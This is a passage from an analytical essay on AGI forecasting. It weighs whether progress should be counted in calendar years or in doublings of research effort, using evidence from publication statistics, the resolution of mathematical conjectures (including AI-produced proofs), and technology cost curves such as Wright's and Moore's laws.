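To explain it, he suggested that publishing a paper means clearing eight hurdles. A researcher has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognize a worthwhile result, decide when to stop, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and make the changes the journal requests. The rate of publication is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each hurdle, so modest advantages multiply. Someone twice as good as a colleague at three of the hurdles publishes eight times as much, and someone 50% better at all eight publishes about 26 times as much (1.5^8).

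The shape of the distribution does not confirm this explanation. Commenters on *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, an ecologist's essay about the paper, pointed out that the Matthew effect could produce a similar distribution. The Matthew effect is the tendency of recognition and funding to go to people who already have them. If early luck brings grants, and grants bring more papers, output will be very unequal even among equally able people.

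Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate ability from luck in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016). They modelled a paper's citations as the product of a number Q, which differs between scientists but stays constant throughout a career, and a luck factor drawn from the same distribution for everyone. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of their papers, from the first to the last.

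Each paper in a scientist's career therefore has roughly the same chance of being their most cited. Expected citations still differ between scientists, because one with twice the Q gets twice the citations for the same luck. Q may also not be constant over a career. *Publish or Perish* (2023), a study of 5.6 million biomedical articles, found that the quality of research falls steadily over a career. This decline is easy to miss because more able authors keep publishing for longer.

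### What Price's rule does and does not imply

In the 1960s the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that half of a field's papers come from a group as large as the square root of its number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, ten would write half the papers.

Under Price's law, half of a field's output comes from a group whose size is the square root of the field's headcount. The rule describes how output is divided among researchers, but people often take it to mean that total output grows only with the square root of headcount, so that 100 times as many researchers would produce ten times as much. Suppose 100 researchers write 200 papers, and the top ten write 100 of them, or ten each. If the field grows to 10,000 researchers who still average two papers, they write 20,000, and the top 100 write 10,000 of them, or 100 each. The rule holds at both sizes, although total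 output has grown in proportion to headcount.

Output would grow with the square root of the number of authors only if the most prolific authors still wrote ten papers each, and Price's rule doesn't require that. Publication records also contradict square-root growth. The numbers of papers and authors have both grown exponentially over the past century, and *Productivity of a Scientist* reports that the number of papers per scientist stayed at around two a year for most of that time. With square-root growth, papers per scientist would have fallen to a tenth whenever the number of authors grew 100-fold.

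Papers are not the same as progress, so a steady number of papers per author doesn't show that λ is 1. But Price's rule is no reason to set λ to 0.5 either. It also implies that output is much more concentrated than Lotka's rule does. In the imaginary field above, with about 1,600 authors, the top 40 would write half the papers under Price's rule. Under Lotka's rule, they write only about a fifth, and it takes just over 200 people to produce half.

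### Four ways to weight a researcher-year

A forecaster can give each person's year a weight and add up the weights instead of the people. Every available weight has a bias.

Pay is the easiest measure to find, but weighting researchers' years by pay understates how much their output differs. Shockley observed that the best-paid researchers earned only 50% to 100% more than their colleagues, while the most productive published many times as much.

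Citations vary more, but they partly measure fame. They also rise as a field grows, because there are more new papers to cite each old one. Citation counts also leave out work that companies keep secret. At a minimum, a forecaster should compare researchers only with others who published in the same year.

Weighting researchers by their past output favours people who share papers. The average scientist's output had risen to about 2.5 papers a year by 2015 because papers had more coauthors, and some laboratory technicians have their names on hundreds of papers. Publishing habits also differ between fields. In 2017 the magazine *US News and World Report* ranked computer science departments by their journal papers, although computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. The Computing Research Association called the ranking "nonsense". A count of AI research based on journals would also leave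 out conference papers.

Counting only top researchers avoids weighting everyone else, but the result depends on how the forecaster defines the top. Using a fixed number, such as the best 100, keeps measured effort from growing. Using a fixed percentage makes it grow exactly as fast as headcount. Choosing people because their work later proved important relies on hindsight about which lines of research succeeded, and leaves out capable people who tried something else.

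To see how much the choice matters, suppose ten people start a field, 30 more join after ten years and another 60 after twenty, and nobody leaves. Per person, the second group earns 80% as much as the founders and gets 30% as many citations. The third earns 60% as much and gets 10% as many. Each founder's year has a weight of 1.

| | Unweighted | Weighted by pay | Weighted by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
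| Effort in first decade | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Effort in second decade | 400 | 340 | 190 |
| Effort in third decade | 1,000 | 700 | 250 |
| Cumulative effort after 30 years | 1,500 | 1,140 | 540 |
| Doublings of cumulative effort since year 10 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Weighting researchers by pay hardly changes the number of doublings, while weighting them by citations cuts it by more than a third. Pay probably understates the differences between researchers and citations probably exaggerate them, so the best figure likely lies between the two.

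### When the ablest enter first

The field in the table also shows how selection can exaggerate a fall in research productivity. Headcount is ten times as large in the third decade as in the first, so if the field's technology improves by the same percentage every decade, progress per person falls tenfold. Progress per unit of citation-weighted effort falls only 2.5-fold. The rest of the apparent decline comes from hiring people who contribute less, not from the research getting harder.

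Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated that the average ability of researchers in the United States fell by 48.9% between 1960 and 2017, as their number rose more than sixfold and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. In a July 2026 appendix that extends the data to 2021, they put the fall at 52.6%.

They inferred ability from earnings. If a profession starts admitting less able people, its members' earnings should become more unequal, and US researchers' earnings did. They also followed graduates over a few years and found that people who left research had earned about 8% less than those who stayed. This suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher.

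Almost all of the estimated fall comes from wider access to college. Graduates rose from about 10% of the labour force to 37%, so the average graduate became less exceptional. Research employed a shrinking share of graduates, and this tighter selection offset a small part of the fall.

Dividing research spending by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, doesn't correct for differences in ability. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers at $100,000 each, then adds 100 who are half as able and earn half as much. Effective effort rises from 100 to 150. Spending rises to $15 million and the average wage falls to $75,000, so dividing spending by the average wage gives 200, the headcount. The correct divisor is the price of a fixed amount of ability, here $100,000, but nobody can work that out from average wages without knowing average ability.

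Correcting for ability reduces β considerably. With technology growing at 1.5% a year and λ set to 1, Ekerdt and Wu's estimate falls from 1.72 to 0.93. They used 2.6% a year for growth in the number of researchers, which is too low for a sixfold rise over 57 years. At about 3.1%, β would fall from 2.1 to 1.3. Either way, β remains well above 0, so the usual case for counting raw effort still fails. But the correction does bring β closer to 1, as the case based on absolute gains requires.

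The estimate of ability relies on the strong assumption that selection caused the entire rise in earnings inequality among graduates. If new technology or changes in pay-setting caused part of it, ability fell by less than estimated. In Ekerdt and Wu's model, the pay advantage of graduates would have been about 32% higher without the fall in their average ability, which is reassuringly close to the figure of around 30% in an earlier study by Carneiro and Lee. But the model also holds the distribution of ability in the whole population fixed, so it leaves out any general improvement in education.

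Patents are a more direct measure of research output. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may simply have had less experience. New researchers may also need longer to learn what is already known, which would mean research is getting harder rather than researchers becoming less able.

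### Credit, teams and undiscovered talent

The Matthew effect weakens the case for giving newcomers low weights. If the founders of a field collect citations partly because they are famous, people who joined later contributed more than their citations suggest, and headcount is a better measure of research effort than it seems. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate avoids this problem because it uses earnings, although reputation can raise pay too.

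Stars also depend on the people around them. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* compared applicants to MIT's economics doctoral programme whom the admissions committee had ranked similarly. Those who graduated from eight elite schools went on to produce 60% to 75% more publications, adjusted for impact, than those who graduated from other US schools. Part of what looks like individual ability therefore comes from the institution. A forecaster who counts only the stars would miss the effect of hiring the colleagues and assistants who make them productive.

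A larger field may also find more exceptional researchers. If nobody can tell who will be good at research until they try it, newcomers are as talented on average as the people already there. A field with ten times as many researchers then has ten times as many people at every level of talent, and average quality doesn't fall. But the MIT study is evidence against this extreme case, because the committee's rankings predicted long-run research success well. Employers who can recognize talent early will tend to hire the most promising people first.

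Average quality has not necessarily fallen in AI, however. Ekerdt and Wu's effect comes from research taking a growing share of a whole country's workforce, whereas AI is a small field that can recruit from physics, mathematics and the rest of computer science. The founders of an obscure field are not necessarily the ablest people who could have worked in it, so when AI's pay and prestige rise, it can attract abler people while growing.

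### How weighting changes the number of trials

Weighting has no effect on the calendar count, and on the log-effort count only changes in average quality matter. If every researcher-year in the imaginary field had a weight of 0.3, cumulative effort would grow from 30 to 450 instead of from 100 to 1,500. Both are 15-fold increases, or 3.9 doublings. In general, if the average weight is a constant q, weighted cumulative effort is qR, and

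ln(qR) = ln q + ln R

Because the weight q is constant, any percentage increase in R raises qR by the same percentage. This holds even if output is extremely unequal, as long as the mix of strong and weak researchers stays the same. On the raw-effort count, a constant weight changes the number of trials, but the forecaster can offset this by changing the chance of success per trial.

Falling researcher quality slows the log-effort count. At Davidson's 11% annual growth for AI research, cumulative effort doubles every 6.6 years. The 48.9% fall in quality that Ekerdt and Wu report over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. If the quality of AI researchers fell at that rate, each doubling would take 7.5 years.

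A decline in the average quality of AI researchers wouldn't necessarily lower Davidson's forecast, because quality may also be falling in the ordinary field he compares AI with. If quality falls by 1.2% a year in both, doublings of effort slow down proportionally more in the ordinary field, from one every 16 years to one every 23. In that case AI has about 3.1 times as many trials a year as the ordinary field, up from 2.5, which raises the forecast. The forecast would fall only if the average quality of AI researchers declined by more than about 3% a year.

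## How long open problems waited and when discoveries coincided

Weighting years by research effort matters only if more effort brings discoveries sooner. An old view holds that it often doesn't, because an idea needs time to mature, and until then the number of people looking for it makes little difference. If that is right, calendar years are a suitable measure for any goal that depends on insight. Mathematics is a good place to test this view, because proofs need no experiments and records usually show when someone posed a problem and when someone solved it.

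### Conjectures listed on Wikipedia

*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes a study by AI Impacts, a research group that collects evidence on the future of AI. In 2014 the group looked up conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed each one and when, if ever, they resolved it. It updated the list in 2020.

Nobody knows how long the open conjectures will stay open, but leaving them out would make waits look too short. The group therefore used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts each open conjecture up to its present age and then drops it. Suppose a list has ten conjectures, and mathematicians resolve one at age 20, leaving 90% open. Four others are still open but only 30 years old, so they drop out at 30. Mathematicians then resolve one of the remaining five at age 50. The estimated share still open after 50 years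 is 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%.

For the real list, an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits closely:

share still open after t years = 2^(−t/117)

On this curve, half the conjectures are still open after 117 years and a quarter after 234. Each year, 0.59% of the conjectures still open are resolved, so an open conjecture of any age has a 1 in 169 chance of being resolved in the next year. Davidson's figure for mathematical conjectures, about 1 in 170, is the same after rounding.

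If every conjecture needed about a century to mature, the share still open would stay near 100% for decades and then drop steeply. If solving a conjecture required a chain of steps, its yearly chance of being solved would also start low and rise. The fit shows neither pattern, although conjectures that take very different times to mature could together produce a smooth curve.

The exponential shape is uncertain. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had resolved 60. Their best exponential fit gave each open conjecture a 1% chance of being resolved per year, or a half-life of 69 years. But three other distributions, in which the yearly chance changes with the conjecture's age, fitted about as well.

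They also used their fit to estimate a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. (The problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.) A 1% chance each year gives that figure over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But the problem was still open in 2012, and with a constant yearly chance, the years already passed don't make a later solution more likely. The chance over the remaining 12 years was only about 11%.

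### Why a constant yearly chance is weak evidence

The number of mathematicians grew enormously while these conjectures were open. Hisano and Sornette use world population as a proxy for this growth, which they think it probably understates. If each researcher-year had the same chance of success, the chance of solving a conjecture in a given year should have risen as the field grew. A constant yearly chance therefore seems to favour counting calendar years or doublings of effort, since cumulative effort in a steadily growing field doubles at regular intervals.

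The inference fails if some conjectures are much harder than others. In the table, effort on each conjecture grows by 2% a year from the day someone poses it, and half the conjectures are still open after 117 years.

| What has a constant chance of success | Open after 50 years | Open after 117 years | Open after 234 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year, or each doubling of the field's effort | 74% | 50% | 25% |
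| Each researcher-year, with all conjectures equally hard | 88% | 50% | 0.04% |
| Each researcher-year, with difficulty varying widely | 74% | 50% | 25% |

In the last row, growing effort raises the chance for every conjecture that is still open. But mathematicians solve the easy ones first, so those left are harder on average, and the two effects cancel. The cancellation is exact if the chance per researcher-year follows a gamma distribution (a standard skewed distribution) of a suitable scale. With shape α, growth rate g, effort L₀ in the first year and cumulative effort R since the conjecture was posed,

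share still open = (1 + gR/L₀)^(−α) = e^(−αgt)

A growth rate of 2% and an α of 0.3 reproduce the AI Impacts curve. This requires conjectures at the hard end of the list to be more than a thousand times as hard as those at the easy end, which is plausible for a list that ranges from minor puzzles to the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson's raw-effort forecast settles at a constant 9% a year for the same reason.

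Effort per conjecture may also not have grown. Hisano and Sornette estimate that the number of new conjectures rose by about 2% a year, and think this roughly matched the growth in the number of mathematicians. If it did, and attention spread over more problems, each problem got about as many researcher-years per year as before, and every count predicts a constant yearly chance of a solution.

Fame also distorts the record. Bergal notes that people may remember an old conjecture because someone solved it, or because it was unusually hard. Hisano and Sornette suspect that the list lacks many conjectures that were proved within a few decades, before becoming famous. Adding these would raise the estimated chance of a proof in the early years, so the yearly chance would fall as a conjecture aged.

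Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, examined 61 conjectures that mathematicians had proved since 1960 and found no significant change over the decades in the time between statement and proof. They take this as evidence that knowledge grows at a steady pace, although the number of papers grows exponentially. But a larger field could solve new conjectures sooner while also clearing a backlog of old ones, which would leave the average wait for solved problems about the same. The researchers' main measure, an index calculated from citation networks, also rises by a roughly constant amount each year, but they acknowledge that this new index is not yet widely accepted.

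### Discoveries made more than once

Discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time are another argument for ripening. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gives well-known examples such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and evolution by natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions don't depend on any single inventor and are inevitable once their preconditions are in place.

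*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need a special explanation. He pointed to Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. Other scientists made them again without knowing of his work.

When people independently make the same discovery, that is evidence that individuals are replaceable, but not that discoveries need a fixed number of years. If ideas arrive when their prerequisites do, extra researchers can't do much to hurry the last step, but they might produce the prerequisites sooner, since those also come from research. Newton and Leibniz, for example, both developed calculus from earlier work on curves and areas, which more mathematicians might have finished sooner.

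Simultaneous discoveries may also be a sign of crowding. Suppose that each possible discovery in a field attracts, on average, one team able to make it this decade, and that teams choose their topics independently. By chance alone, 37% of the possible discoveries will have no such team, 37% will have exactly one, and 26% will have two or more, making them multiples. Multiples will then be 42% of the discoveries made, without any ripening. Doubling the number of teams raises the share of possible discoveries made from 63% to 86%, an increase of only 37%. In a field with a tenth as many teams, only 5% of the discoveries made are multiples, and doubling the number of teams produces 90% more discoveries.

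The share of discoveries that are multiples would therefore help show how much extra researchers add. That share can't be calculated from Ogburn and Thomas's list of 148 multiples, because they didn't count discoveries that only one person made.

These explanations can be hard to tell apart. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge hours earlier. Earlier research could explain the timing, since Buckmaster and Alpöge built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. But powerful AI had also just become available, and Buckmaster had been in contact with OpenAI, so the two efforts may not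 have been fully independent.

### AI solutions to long-open problems

Until recently, research effort in mathematics grew so steadily that its effect could not be separated from the effect of time. AI has since provided the sudden change in effort needed to distinguish the two.

Some early AI successes showed how little attention many open problems had received. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked as open in a database of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more, which had stayed listed as open after they were solved. Two young enthusiasts thought they had solved one problem with AI, but a 1977 paper by Erdős already contained an answer.

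Other problems stayed open despite real attempts. In 1983 Yurii Nesterov proposed a faster way to find the minimum of a function, but nobody could prove that it always converges to the right answer. Ernest Ryu, who had tried the problem before, returned to it 42 years later, in October 2025, with ChatGPT, checking its arguments and feeding back the correct parts. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that he proved a simplified version in about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

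On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had posed in 1946. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so it may have stood for so long partly because too few people looked for a counterexample. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published on 1 August, presented ten more results on long-standing problems.

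A much larger release followed on 6 October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. OpenAI classed 63% of these (about 234) as fully solved, and had solved special cases of another 27%. Of the 372 results, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October. Dent (2026) notes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

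On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release, once several independent programs had checked it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky that a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

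### What ended the waits

At the AI Impacts rate of 1 in 169, mathematicians would solve about 24 of 4,000 open problems in a year. OpenAI's model fully solved about ten times that many in one release. The comparison is rough, since the two lists contain different problems, but the gap is too large for calendar time to explain. Ripening could explain it only if ideas in many separate branches of mathematics happened to mature in the same few months. It is far more likely that these problems had stayed unsolved because they lacked enough effort or someone able to solve them.

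The Riemann hypothesis is the best case for the other side. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge also needed months of work with Claude, whereas most of the October results took one prompt. Nobody could have written this proof in 1859, however many people had tried, because a large body of theorems was missing. But mathematicians produced those theorems by doing research. Some of that research had to be done in sequence, which sets a minimum time, but nothing in the record suggests that the minimum was close to 167 years.

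About 90% of the 4,000 problems yielded no published result in October. The mathematician Terence Tao had earlier said that AI models are good at finding the easy problems in long lists, and the problems solved in October may well be the easier ones. This fits the idea that problems vary widely in difficulty, which would reconcile the Wikipedia curve with the raw-effort count.

Proofs also suit fast research unusually well, because a computer can check one as soon as it is written. AI researchers often have to train a model before they know whether an idea works. So although the results of 2026 are strong evidence against a fixed ripening time for ideas, they provide little evidence about delays from experiments.

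They also don't settle whether to count researcher-years or doublings, because nobody knows how many researcher-years the AI work was worth. The average result in October took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. For 372 results, that comes to about 1,100 hours, or just over half of one person's working year. Even if all 4,000 attempts took as long, the total would be about six working years. A forecaster who treated those hours as equal to human hours would record almost no extra effort in mathematics in 2026, but weighting them by the problems solved would show a huge increase.

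## Cost series: forecasting by date or by cumulative production

Manufacturing records allow a more direct comparison of time and accumulated effort than the history of mathematics does. For many products, they give the unit cost and the number made each year, often for decades. Forecasters disagree about whether to predict cost from the date or from the total made so far. This is much the same disagreement as that between the calendar and log-effort counts.

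### Two rules for falling costs

Moore's law originally described transistors on a chip. In its generalized form, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each year. If t is the number of years since the start, then

cost = B × e^(−mt)

where B is the starting cost and m is the yearly rate of decline.

Wright's law, or the experience curve, comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. Cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, x:

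cost = B × x^(−w)

Here B is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−w).

Moore's law and Wright's law both match cases of the idea production function if A is the number of units a dollar buys. Moore's law is the case where λ and β are both 0, which leads to the calendar count. Wright's law is the case where λ is 1 and β is above 0, which leads to the log-effort count, with units produced in place of researcher-years.

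*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) uses 41 years of data on solar modules, in which the price fell by about 11% a year while cumulative production grew by 37% a year. It estimates w at 0.38, so each doubling of production cut the price by 23%. The table uses these figures to forecast the price in ten years of a module that costs $1 today.

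| Yearly output over the ten years | Growth in cumulative production | Forecast by date | Forecast by cumulative production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing by 37% a year | 24-fold | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Stays at today's level | 4.2-fold | $0.30 | $0.58 |
| Grows by 89% a year | 290-fold | $0.30 | $0.12 |

### Hindcasts for 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two rules and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors and industrial chemicals to beer. Each series covered between 10 and 39 years. They tested the rules by hindcasting, in which they chose a past year, fitted a rule only to earlier data, and compared its forecasts with what happened next.

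Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law did nearly as well. At long range Moore's law was slightly worse, by a margin on the edge of statistical significance. A rule based on yearly rather than cumulative production did worse at short range, which suggests that manufacturers learn from experience as well as saving money by producing on a large scale. A rule that combined the date with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

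Error here is the square root of the gap between the logarithms (base 10) of forecast and actual cost. For the five remaining rules, it started between 0.16 and 0.19 and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year. A typical forecast from any of them was therefore wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. Error differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

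The test overstates even the small lead of Wright's law, because the forecasts used actual figures for later production, which a forecaster would in practice have to predict as well as cost.

### Sahal's observation

Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two rules could be so hard to tell apart. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = Ce^(gt), where C is its starting level. Then t = ln(x/C)/g, and putting this into Moore's law gives

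cost = B × (x/C)^(−m/g)

If a product's cost falls exponentially at rate m while its production grows exponentially at rate g, its cost will follow Wright's law with w = m/g, whether or not experience has any effect. For solar modules, m is 0.121 and g is 0.318, so m/g is 0.38, the same as the fitted w. Across 62 technologies, Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case and that m/g was close to the fitted w.

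Good and bad years in production do little to distinguish the two rules, because adding up past output smooths them out. Suppose output normally adds 10% a year to cumulative production, and a strike halves output for one year. Cumulative production still rises by 5%, which leaves it less than 5% below its usual path. For one kind of computer memory chip, Lafond and colleagues found that yearly growth in output had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, while the figure for cumulative output was only 13. Research effort accumulates in the same way, so a brief cut in AI funding would do little to distinguish counting by years from counting by doublings.

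Lafond and colleagues also ran hindcasts on 51 technologies, again supplying the actual later production to Wright's law. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. Other researchers have found larger differences, in both directions. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth, which found that cumulative production predicted costs far better than the date did, and a 2016 study by Christopher Magee and co-authors, which measured experience by patents per year and found that costs fell exponentially even in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. Magee's result is more relevant here because patents are closer to research than units produced are, and it favours the calendar count.

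As with research effort, counting doublings of production requires an estimate of how much came before the records began. Lafond and colleagues estimated this by dividing the first recorded year's output by its growth rate. For a product whose output grows 1% a year, this adds 100 times the first year's output, so the estimated w depends heavily on a quantity nobody observed.

### How far costs stray from the trend

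Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large an error to expect when forecasting by date. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, cost changes by a constant average percentage plus a random shock, and later years don't reverse the shock. If the shocks have standard deviation K and the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes (a different m from the one in Moore's law), the variance of a forecast τ years ahead is

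K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the brackets comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the trend.

For solar modules K is 0.153. With 40 yearly changes as data, a ten-year forecast has a standard deviation of 0.54 in logarithms, or a factor of 1.7. The cost therefore has about a two-in-three chance of falling between $0.17 and $0.51, around the forecast of $0.30. Under Wright's law, ten years without any growth in output would raise the forecast to $0.58, just outside that range. Data from a single product would therefore rarely show which rule is right, even if its output stopped growing for a decade.

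Farmer and Lafond tested their method on 53 technologies and found that it predicted the size of its forecast errors well once they allowed for correlation between shocks in successive years. But all 53 had a clear record of improvement. Their comparison also includes coal, whose price has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and US nuclear power, whose cost has risen two- or threefold since the first commercial plants. A forecaster who expects AGI research to keep advancing with time or cumulative effort is assuming that it is more like solar panels, which have become cheaper, than like nuclear power.

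### American war production

To separate the two rules, economists need a period when output grew unevenly, and they need to know that falling costs didn't cause the growth. Suppose experience has no effect on cost, which falls by 5% a year for other reasons. If demand rises by 1% for each 1% fall in cost, and by another 5% a year regardless of cost, production grows by about 10% a year. The data will then fit Wright's law with w = 0.5, as if each doubling of cumulative production cut costs by 29%.

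The Second World War came close to meeting both conditions. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) used records of US military production, which surged, levelled off and then declined with the needs of the war. Ford began producing the M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had fallen sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling.

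They estimated how much costs changed with time and with experience in a single equation:

change in log cost = −a − b × (change in log cumulative production)

Here a is the monthly fall that would occur without new production, and b is the effect of experience. They applied the equation to three sets of records.

| Records | Series | Monthly fall in cost | Share due to elapsed time | Fall per doubling of cumulative production, apart from time |
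|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 6.6% | 33% | 14% |
| Unit cost of military products | 523 | 0.8% | 60% | 4% |
| Contract prices by branch of the army | 7 | 0.8% | 54% | 7% |

Time accounted for 2.2 percentage points of the 6.6% monthly fall in labour, for example. Cumulative production rose by about 20% a month, which, with b at 0.217, accounts for the other 4.4 points. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that time and experience mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

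The labour records are the strongest evidence that experience has an effect, because the effect remained when each product could have its own time trend. In the contract prices, the effect disappeared under the same test, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war, but they judge that no plausible guess would raise the share due to time above about 70%.

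"Elapsed time" in these results means everything that did not rise and fall with production of the same item. It could include new machinery, ideas from other industries and military research, for which there were no monthly figures by product. The results therefore don't show that waiting alone lowers costs. Some of the apparent effect of time may be due to effort that the records don't count.

The roughly equal split also depends on how fast production was growing. In the unit-cost records, cumulative production rose by 7.4% a month. If it had risen by 7.4% a year, with the same a and b, experience would have contributed a twelfth as much, and time would have accounted for about 90% of the decline. So an even split during a wartime surge doesn't imply an even split in peacetime.

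### Solar power after its boom

Renewable energy may provide the next large test of the two rules, because the growth of solar power has to slow. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036. Their forecast by date is that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, compared with $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slower growth. They consider this gap small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts, and say the choice between the rules "remains an open question".

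A slowdown of this kind is normal. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that they grew along very similar S-curves, slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Records that run past the rapid stage should separate the two rules better than most of those tested so far.

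Recent forecasting errors don't favour either rule. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of expert opinion with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All the methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

A cost trend can also fail because some components don't get cheaper, as with wind power. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but that the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have not fallen in almost three decades of data. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so they expect wind electricity to approach a minimum of about $35 per megawatt-hour. Extending the past trend in total cost would miss this minimum, whether the forecast counted years or doublings.

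### From costs to AGI

AI forecasters face the statistical problem that Sahal described, but with even less data. A cost record provides a new measurement of progress every year, which let Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer estimate a and b, whereas Davidson allows only one measurement of progress, whether AGI exists.

Cost rules also describe how fast a technology improves, but not how far it has to go. Solar panels became useful on satellites at over $1,000 a watt in today's money, long before they became useful on rooftops, whereas AGI either meets its definition or doesn't. Either rule is therefore relevant to AGI only if equal percentage gains are equally likely to reach it. That would not hold if one necessary ability hardly improved, as happened with installation costs for wind.

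Production differs from research too. A factory mostly repeats a design, and the wartime factories did so more than most, but a researcher usually learns little from repeating a finished experiment. The two are still related, because companies that sell more of a product have more reason to study how to make it. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite work on a chemical manufacturer where costs followed experience most closely for products that had their own research projects. But they also cite Jeffrey Funk and Magee's finding that some technologies improve considerably before anyone sells them. AGI is at that stage, so cumulative production is still zero and can't measure progress toward it.

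Cost records are weak evidence about which unit to use for AGI. The peacetime series give almost no reason to prefer either the calendar count or the log-effort count. The wartime records are evidence against using either alone, since costs fell with both experience and time, even when the other was held fixed.

A forecaster could therefore count a mixture of time and cumulative effort. Suppose, for illustration, that half the progress in Davidson's ordinary field, where effort grows by 4.3% a year, comes from cumulative effort and half from everything that changes with time. A field whose effort grows by 11% a year would then have about 1.8 times as many trials a year as the ordinary field, compared with 2.5 times on the log-effort count. A year in which its cumulative effort doubled would count as eight or nine ordinary years rather than 16. The wartime values of a and b would give time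 a much larger share in the ordinary field, because effort there grows so slowly, but part of that share may be research and investment missing from the records. Similarly, chipmakers make AI research more productive but aren't included in a count of AI researchers.

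## Crash programs and how far they shortened the calendar

A crash program, unlike most wartime production, tries to achieve something new by a deadline, with far more people and money than the work would normally get. If this gets the work done much sooner, a year of intense effort should count for more than an ordinary year, but counting in calendar years treats them as equal.

### The price of saving time

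Economists describe the trade-off between speed and cost with a time-cost curve, which gives a project's cost for each possible completion date. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for RAND, Nelson (1959) recommended that the US Air Force pay for several competing designs at once when the advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system.

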